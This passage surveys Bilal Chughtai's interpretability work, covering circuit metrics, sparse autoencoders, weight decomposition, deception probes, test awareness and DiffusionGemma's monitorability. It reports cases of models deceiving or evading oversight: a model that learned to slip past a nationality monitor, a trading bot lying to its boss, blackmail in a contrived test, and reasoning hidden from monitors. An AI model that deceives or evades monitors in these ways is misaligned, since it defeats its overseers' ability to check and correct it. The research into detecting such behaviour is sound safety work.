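Chughtai and his coauthors also criticised earlier circuit studies for explaining only part of a task. One such study examined a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". It measured how strongly the model preferred Mary to John, which leaves out how the model works out that a name should come next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the score for such a circuit also depends heavily on how researchers do the ablation. The original score was the 87% of its preference for Mary that the model kept when average activations from similar prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. Other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, or using activations from a single other prompt instead of an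 average, gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. More fundamentally, different ablations test different tasks. In a toy transformer built from a known program, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection seemed unnecessary when its activations were swapped for those from another input, because the positions stayed intact, but setting it to zero destroyed them. Similarly, setting activations to zero in GPT-2 tests whether a circuit includes the decision to output a name, while averaging over similar prompts takes that decision for granted. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric.

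### Features of the activations and features of the model

Circuit studies of this kind use whole heads and layers as their parts. Many researchers want smaller parts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for separating these features. An SAE rewrites the activations at one place in a model as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few directions at a time. The standard training objective doesn't depend on what the model later does with the activations.

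In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research, Lucius Bushnaq and Chughtai argue that this is a fundamental problem. They use "features of the activations" to mean whatever best describes the statistical pattern of the numbers in a layer. They use "features of the model" to mean the parts that the model's own computations use, which would give the simplest diagram of how the whole model works. They argue that any method that decomposes one layer in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, and they give four examples of how these can differ from features of the model.

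Activations can reflect structure in the data that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but in the training data they always lie on a complicated curve. The activations will also lie on a curve, and an SAE will find it even though the model doesn't use it. Real data is full of such regularities, and no model can use them all. Bushnaq and Chughtai add that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on the SAE's training data, which is a problem if the aim is to learn about the model.

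One response is to test each feature by steering, which means changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. This catches features that have no effect. The reply in the comments was that steering gives some evidence that a feature matters but can't distinguish the model's own feature from one that points in a similar direction. If the model reads a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with the SAE's, steering along the SAE's direction still has 80% of the effect on what the model reads. It is also often unclear how steering should change the output if the feature is right.

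Now suppose the model does use the curve, and represents positions along it with 100 directions, close together where precision matters and farther apart elsewhere. An SAE with a 500-entry dictionary might divide the same curve into 500 short segments. Its dictionary could describe the activations well and still have little in common with the model's 100 directions.

Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau had found a real curve of this sort in July 2024, during a few days' work in Nanda's MATS group. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each token's position to the token's own vector, and the position vectors form a smooth curve. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (2024), they studied an SAE trained on these sums before the first layer. Because the only inputs are a token and a position, they could calculate every possible activation. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 dictionary entries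 responded to position, almost regardless of the token. The first few positions each had their own entry, while the other position entries each covered a range.

Each of these entries is easy to describe accurately, but a list of 50 such descriptions leaves out how the positions are arranged along the curve. The dictionary also failed beyond the 128 positions the SAE was trained on, where its entries responded as if the text were at much earlier positions. An entry for arrows such as "->" began to respond to the fragment "leep". Chughtai and Lau note that this failure may matter little for newer models, which encode position differently. Their study shows an SAE cutting a curve into pieces, but it doesn't establish which pieces GPT-2's later layers use, so it supports only half of the example.

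Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and would need two entries for each object. It could also learn the four combinations, such as "red square", and would need only one. Training rewards using fewer entries, so the SAE will learn the combinations. The same activations fit two explanations, as in the dispute over the group networks.

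SAEs don't always merge features. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, the SAE would keep them separate, because the combinations would need nine entries and the separate features only six. But the authors pointed out in the comments that the model might be using the combinations in that case, since the sparsest description isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

One commenter replied that merged features are still useful, because people can understand "red square" and work out the effect of "red" by looking at red squares and red circles together. The authors' side answered that one could defend raw neurons in the same way. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, and the model's features are combinations of them, but the task is to find the right combinations. If researchers have to study later layers to find them, decomposing a single layer hasn't worked. The commenter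 is still right for some purposes, since "red square" is meaningful to a person in a way that a list of neuron values usually isn't. In June 2026, for example, the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, described an SAE trained on one layer's activations averaged over each turn of a conversation, which captured more of a transcript's general character than a standard SAE did. But Bushnaq and Chughtai warn that even for monitoring a model, features without a clean causal role could mislead.

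**By-products of a calculation.** Three neurons can compute x² exactly for the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

x² = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 the neurons output 3, 2 and 1, and their weighted sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The rest of the model uses only this sum, which is one direction in the three-dimensional space of activations. The other two directions also vary with x, but only because building the curve from these neurons requires it. The activations alone don't show which direction the rest of the model uses.

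With a single output, researchers can look at the output weights. Bushnaq and Chughtai therefore imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 functions that each need ten neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Each function has a ten-dimensional space with perhaps one useful direction, and these spaces overlap. An SAE would probably find many directions that seem related to some subtask but don't line up with the useful ones. These directions might look quite interpretable, and researchers would notice a problem only when the features interacted with the next layer in very complicated ways.

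Some newer tools use information from more than one place in the model. A transcoder, for example, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse dictionary. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't solve the first problem, because if a layer only rotates the activations, an unused curve is still there afterwards and the transcoder will use it in its predictions. There is also no obvious reason for a transcoder to separate colour from shape. The authors agreed. They considered transcoders a step in the right direction but doubted that the basic version of any public method could handle all four examples.

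When another commenter said that the post contained no decisive argument, a reply defending the post agreed that it was "not a knockdown argument" and said the title includes "may be" for that reason. That seems right. The examples show that a good description of one layer can be a bad description of the model, but all except the positional features are hypothetical, and they don't show how often this happens in practice.

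### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and Chughtai proposed three ways to bring in more information about the model. Researchers could guess the form of its features in advance, but they hoped to learn that form from good decompositions. They could use activations or gradients from several layers. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons equals the output weights (1, 2, 2), so it points along the useful direction. Or they could decompose the weights, which Apollo was already trying.

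The third approach has advanced the most since, though Chughtai did not co-write its main 2026 paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026). The paper decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. A second network predicts which of these subcomponents the model needs for each token. Training pushes down the number of subcomponents predicted to be needed, while requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the others is removed.

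Testing "any combination" matters because two subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one changes the answer. A test that removed everything at once would wrongly call both unnecessary. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried random combinations, and VPD also searches for the most damaging ones. This approach should help with unused structure in the data, since a pattern that no weights act on needs no subcomponent.

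VPD found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. It also split up attention layers, including calculations spread over several heads, which has been difficult to do with SAEs and transcoders. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the team trained the methods on matching objectives, although VPD's performance held up better than the others' when tested on an objective it wasn't trained for.

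The reconstruction is still rough. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. The decomposition was fairly robust to a 20-step search for damaging combinations, but not to a 160-step search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but they have not settled how much is enough.

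In a May 2026 post announcing the paper, the team nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A commenter questioned its reliance on parts that matter for only a few tokens, since the circuits behind something like sustained deception might be active on many tokens.

By September, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, had applied a different method to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They decompose activations and weights together, and tie each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. They do this partly because many decompositions can fit the same weights, so the weights alone aren't enough to determine which one is right. But tying weights to activation features could bring back the problems that Bushnaq and Chughtai described. For example, if the dictionary merges "red" and "square",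 the weight components tied to it may have the same mistake.

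## What interpretability can do for AI safety: his work and views since 2025

In January 2025, Chughtai also published a review of the field's unsolved problems, as joint first author with Lee Sharkey. He and his co-authors divide these problems into methods, applications and social questions. One methods problem is how to check an explanation. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network split it into parts, describe what each part does and test the descriptions, but a wrong description can still pass. The applications include monitoring a model's internals for signs of deception. The social questions include how to turn technical findings into something policymakers can use.

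About thirty researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote the review. They note that its positions aren't necessarily those of every author, so its case for reverse engineering isn't a statement of Chughtai's own programme. By the end of the year, he and his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from reverse engineering as a goal.

### Probing for deception

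Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so a model that is simply mistaken isn't being deceptive. The worry is that a capable model could behave just like an honest one whenever it suspects a test, but its activations might still reveal the deception.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers label examples as honest or deceptive, record the activations x at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is higher for the deceptive examples. The probe flags an example as deceptive when its score passes a threshold. Chughtai studied such probes with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and two others in a paper from early 2025.

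By November he was arguing that nobody yet had good enough examples to test deception detectors on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling an answer as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and wants. Lewis Smith proposed the project, developed many of its main ideas and ran the final experiments. Chughtai contributed ideas and earlier experiments, and wrote the paper with Smith.

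Smith and colleagues compare models with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, but then plays outside. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical would help distinguish the two. In one earlier experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal information or a reflex acquired in training. Smith and colleagues guess it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but say further experiments would be needed to find out.

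Roleplay causes a different problem. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a story. If it was playing a character, it wasn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and all except Gemma judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than real prompts. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. These are leading questions, though, and a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks.

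The criticism also applies to Chughtai's own earlier work. His paper with Goldowsky-Dill used a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot, receives an inside tip, and may then lie to its boss about the trade. If the model is only role-playing throughout, a probe that detects the lie may be detecting part of the role-play rather than real deception.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas after MASK prompts, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always worked. They concluded that Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen, in which case its false answer wasn't a lie. They doubted that Gemini was just following instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect.

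All of this stems from a general difficulty with inferring beliefs. It is often possible to work out what an agent believes from what it wants and does. Biologists, for example, can assume that an animal wants food or safety. But a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements.

### Ways round the labelling problem

Researchers could label examples as honest or deceptive using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025, which needed written reasoning for complicated plans. But this method labels any deception missing from the written reasoning as honest, so a probe that only responds to deceptive-sounding words would get a perfect score. Training a model to hold a known false belief doesn't help much either, since researchers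 must then check that it holds the belief. Looking only for statements that the model knows to be false avoids having to identify its intentions, but leaves the problems of roleplay and changing beliefs.

They are more hopeful about agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes in this setting. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning a randomly chosen deceptive case would score higher than a randomly chosen neutral one about 98% of the time. But the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to 1%.

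The agent in these runs was Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore can't have detected anything about Gemini that wasn't in the transcripts. It may still be useful for auditing, but these runs don't test whether probes can find deception that leaves no trace in the text.

A probe trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. For that to work, something consistent would have to happen inside the model whenever it deceives. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for the larger models' reasoning versions. They also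 repeatedly found a direction that carried information about deception and removed it from the activations, which revealed between 20 and nearly 100 such directions. This makes a single "deception feature" look unlikely in these models, though many of the directions could reflect things that only accompany deceptive arguments. Without reliable examples of strategic deception, good accuracy on other examples can't show that a detector would work on it.

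### Pragmatic interpretability

Around the same time, the DeepMind team announced a change of direction in two posts, which Chughtai co-wrote. Nanda explained the change with two examples in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour had found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers addressed this without reverse engineering the model. They took its activations on a prompt about being tested and subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, which gave them a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". Subtracting this direction from the model's activations seemed to stop it from recognising tests, so the researchers could resume testing.

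The other example was the team's own work on SAEs. In the first half of 2024, they tried to make SAEs score better at reconstructing a model's activations, and Nanda thinks they learned little from it. They learned more once they asked what people could do with SAEs. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools such as linear probes did better.

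The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as making future models believe that they aren't being tested, and picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. They try simple methods first. Nanda still wants room for curiosity, but aims to check after two weeks whether an exploration has led to something an objective task can confirm. The work doesn't have to involve a model's internals. For example, if a model put a security hole in important monitoring code, someone would need to establish whether it was confused or malicious, and Nanda thinks interpretability researchers are well prepared for that kind of investigation.

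The case for this is strong where a good proxy task exists. But Smith and colleagues had just argued that the necessary examples don't exist for strategic deception, one of the main reasons for doing interpretability. A researcher who still wants to reverse-engineer whole models could reply that complete understanding would be most valuable here. If people knew what every part of a model did, they could look for deceptive mechanisms, including kinds they hadn't anticipated, without labelled examples. Success on a proxy task also doesn't show that an explanation is right. The networks in the 2023 paper passed several tests for an algorithm they probably weren't running.

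This is a good reason for some people to continue with reverse engineering, but the argument requires a nearly complete explanation of the model, since a deceptive mechanism could be in whatever is left out. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues did not explain even a small model that completely. For now, Nanda's team has more practical results. Reverse engineering cannot yet provide the guarantee it was meant to provide for large models.

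### Comparing models and training stages

Two of the team's 2026 research updates, both co-written by Chughtai, show how broadly the team now defines its work. Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* presents very simple agents that look for differences in behaviour between two models, without needing access to either model's activations. Earlier studies had mostly compared the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts, which can miss rare differences. If a difference shows up on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A diffing agent writes its own prompts, so when it notices something odd, it can try variations to check whether the difference is real. The team found that this worked reliably.

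The other update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, is about where a model's safety-relevant behaviour comes from. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then reward it for successful outputs (reinforcement learning, or RL). The Google DeepMind team took a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained and trained it on Gemini's SFT data. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. This surprised them, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

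The experiment works like an ablation of a training stage. If a trait is present without RL, RL wasn't needed to produce it, although RL could still strengthen or weaken it. RL could also have contributed indirectly, because the SFT data includes transcripts written by models. If those models were trained with RL, the transcripts could carry its effects.

Filtering the SFT data to remove transcripts that show unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly badly, according to the team's follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. The follow-up examines seven possible reasons, using three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and other models don't: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. So developers can know which stage produces a behaviour without yet knowing how to remove it.

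### A model that revises its own text

Chughtai's largest published project of 2026 is about DiffusionGemma, a language model that Google DeepMind released in June. Most language models write one token at a time, and people can read their reasoning as it appears. DiffusionGemma instead fills a canvas of 256 tokens with random text and revises the whole canvas in up to 48 steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked whether this makes its reasoning harder to follow. Chughtai, one of three main contributors, measured the model's serial depth, tested how well monitors could follow its reasoning, and wrote many parts of the paper.

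Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can do between points that people can read. Each step of DiffusionGemma passes on a vector for every position as well as the visible tokens. If people can't read these vectors, all 48 steps form one opaque chain, and the upper bound on its depth is 608,016, about 29 times the 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma model with the same underlying design. If people can read them, DiffusionGemma's figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the worst-case figure is about three times too high in practice.

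The vectors are easier to read than they might have been because the model builds them from its predictions. If it gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30% at some position, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dog". Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and flattened the rest. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks didn't fall.

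They then used 800 prompts from real users to check what the remaining tokens were. Even at the first steps, more than 85% were the same as, or similar in meaning to, a token in the final text at that position or within ten places of it. The vectors mostly contain guesses about the final text. The rest could still contain hidden reasoning, and the researchers say their argument isn't conclusive.

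In Chughtai's monitoring tests, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma, although it wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder. In some tests, researchers changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behaviour, then checked whether a monitor reading its output could tell. In others, every solution had to use one of a few known methods, and the monitor had to find evidence of one. But the responses covered many canvases, which the model writes one after another, so these tests could miss reasoning hidden within a single canvas.

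Readable intermediate states also don't guarantee that people can follow the algorithm. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. At first, its candidate answers included both one-digit and two-digit numbers. By the fourth step its leading answer was 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps, it worked out the reasoning further down the canvas and changed the answer to 8. The final text doesn't show this change.

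In another test, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 would become "1Gold", although the next number, 21, depends on the 3. Chughtai helped discover that DiffusionGemma sometimes solved such tasks by writing the 3, using it to calculate later numbers, and then replacing it. A monitor that read only the final text would miss a step that the answer depended on.

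The overall result is reassuring about DiffusionGemma but less so about its successors, because developers could use larger canvases or train models in ways that make the vectors harder to read. The team hopes others will repeat these measurements, most of which need only simple tools, on new models.

### For and against working at a frontier lab

Chughtai had already accepted a job on a lab's safety team when he published *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. He gives no overall verdict in the post and doesn't compare a lab job with any particular alternative.

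His arguments for doing safety research at a lab are mainly about access and influence. Labs have models that outsiders can't use and far more computing power, which he thought would matter more as mechanistic interpretability came to need more of it. He argues that safety research only helps if it affects an important system. Outsiders have to hope that people at the lab will read their work and act on it, whereas insiders have someone in management who is responsible for making the case for it. This influence matters more if very capable AI is coming soon. He also lists good colleagues, money and career prospects, and says it might be good for a responsible lab to become more powerful, though he notes that this can't be true of every lab.

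However, many more people want these jobs than labs can hire, so the next candidate might do nearly as well. Most researchers at a lab advance an existing agenda, and Chughtai observes that most promising safety agendas began elsewhere. Outside organisations can also challenge a lab's decisions more openly. He warns that colleagues and financial incentives may gradually change a person's views, which he considers mostly a disadvantage. He also warns that changing a lab from within is "probably far harder than you think". A company may use safety research for publicity while it does little for safety. He thinks it reasonable to feel bad about working for an organisation building something so dangerous, even in a safety role.

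Some of these concerns depend on the lab. Chughtai thought financial incentives were somewhat less of a problem at labs whose employees can sell their shares on a public market, such as Google DeepMind, which he later joined. He described DeepMind's interpretability team as relatively open to outside collaboration.

One commenter thought that money and status were the main reasons people take such jobs. Chughtai agreed that the post made the altruistic case. He said he had covered money and status under career prospects, though he might have separated them. Another commenter objected that he had put publicity and the technology's danger too near the end and hadn't discussed how joining a lab might speed up the race between companies. A researcher with lab experience reported a "shocking amount of research freedom" but called that experience unrepresentative.

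Chughtai and a commenter disagreed about replaceability. Chughtai saw the large number of applicants as a reason not to join a lab, since it reduces the difference one person makes. The commenter argued for joining, because if a safety-minded candidate declines, the lab may hire someone who cares less about safety, while the candidate who declined competes for scarce funding outside the labs. This argument assumes that the next candidate would care less. There is some reason to doubt that, since Chughtai described many of the applicants as people who care a great deal about AI going well.
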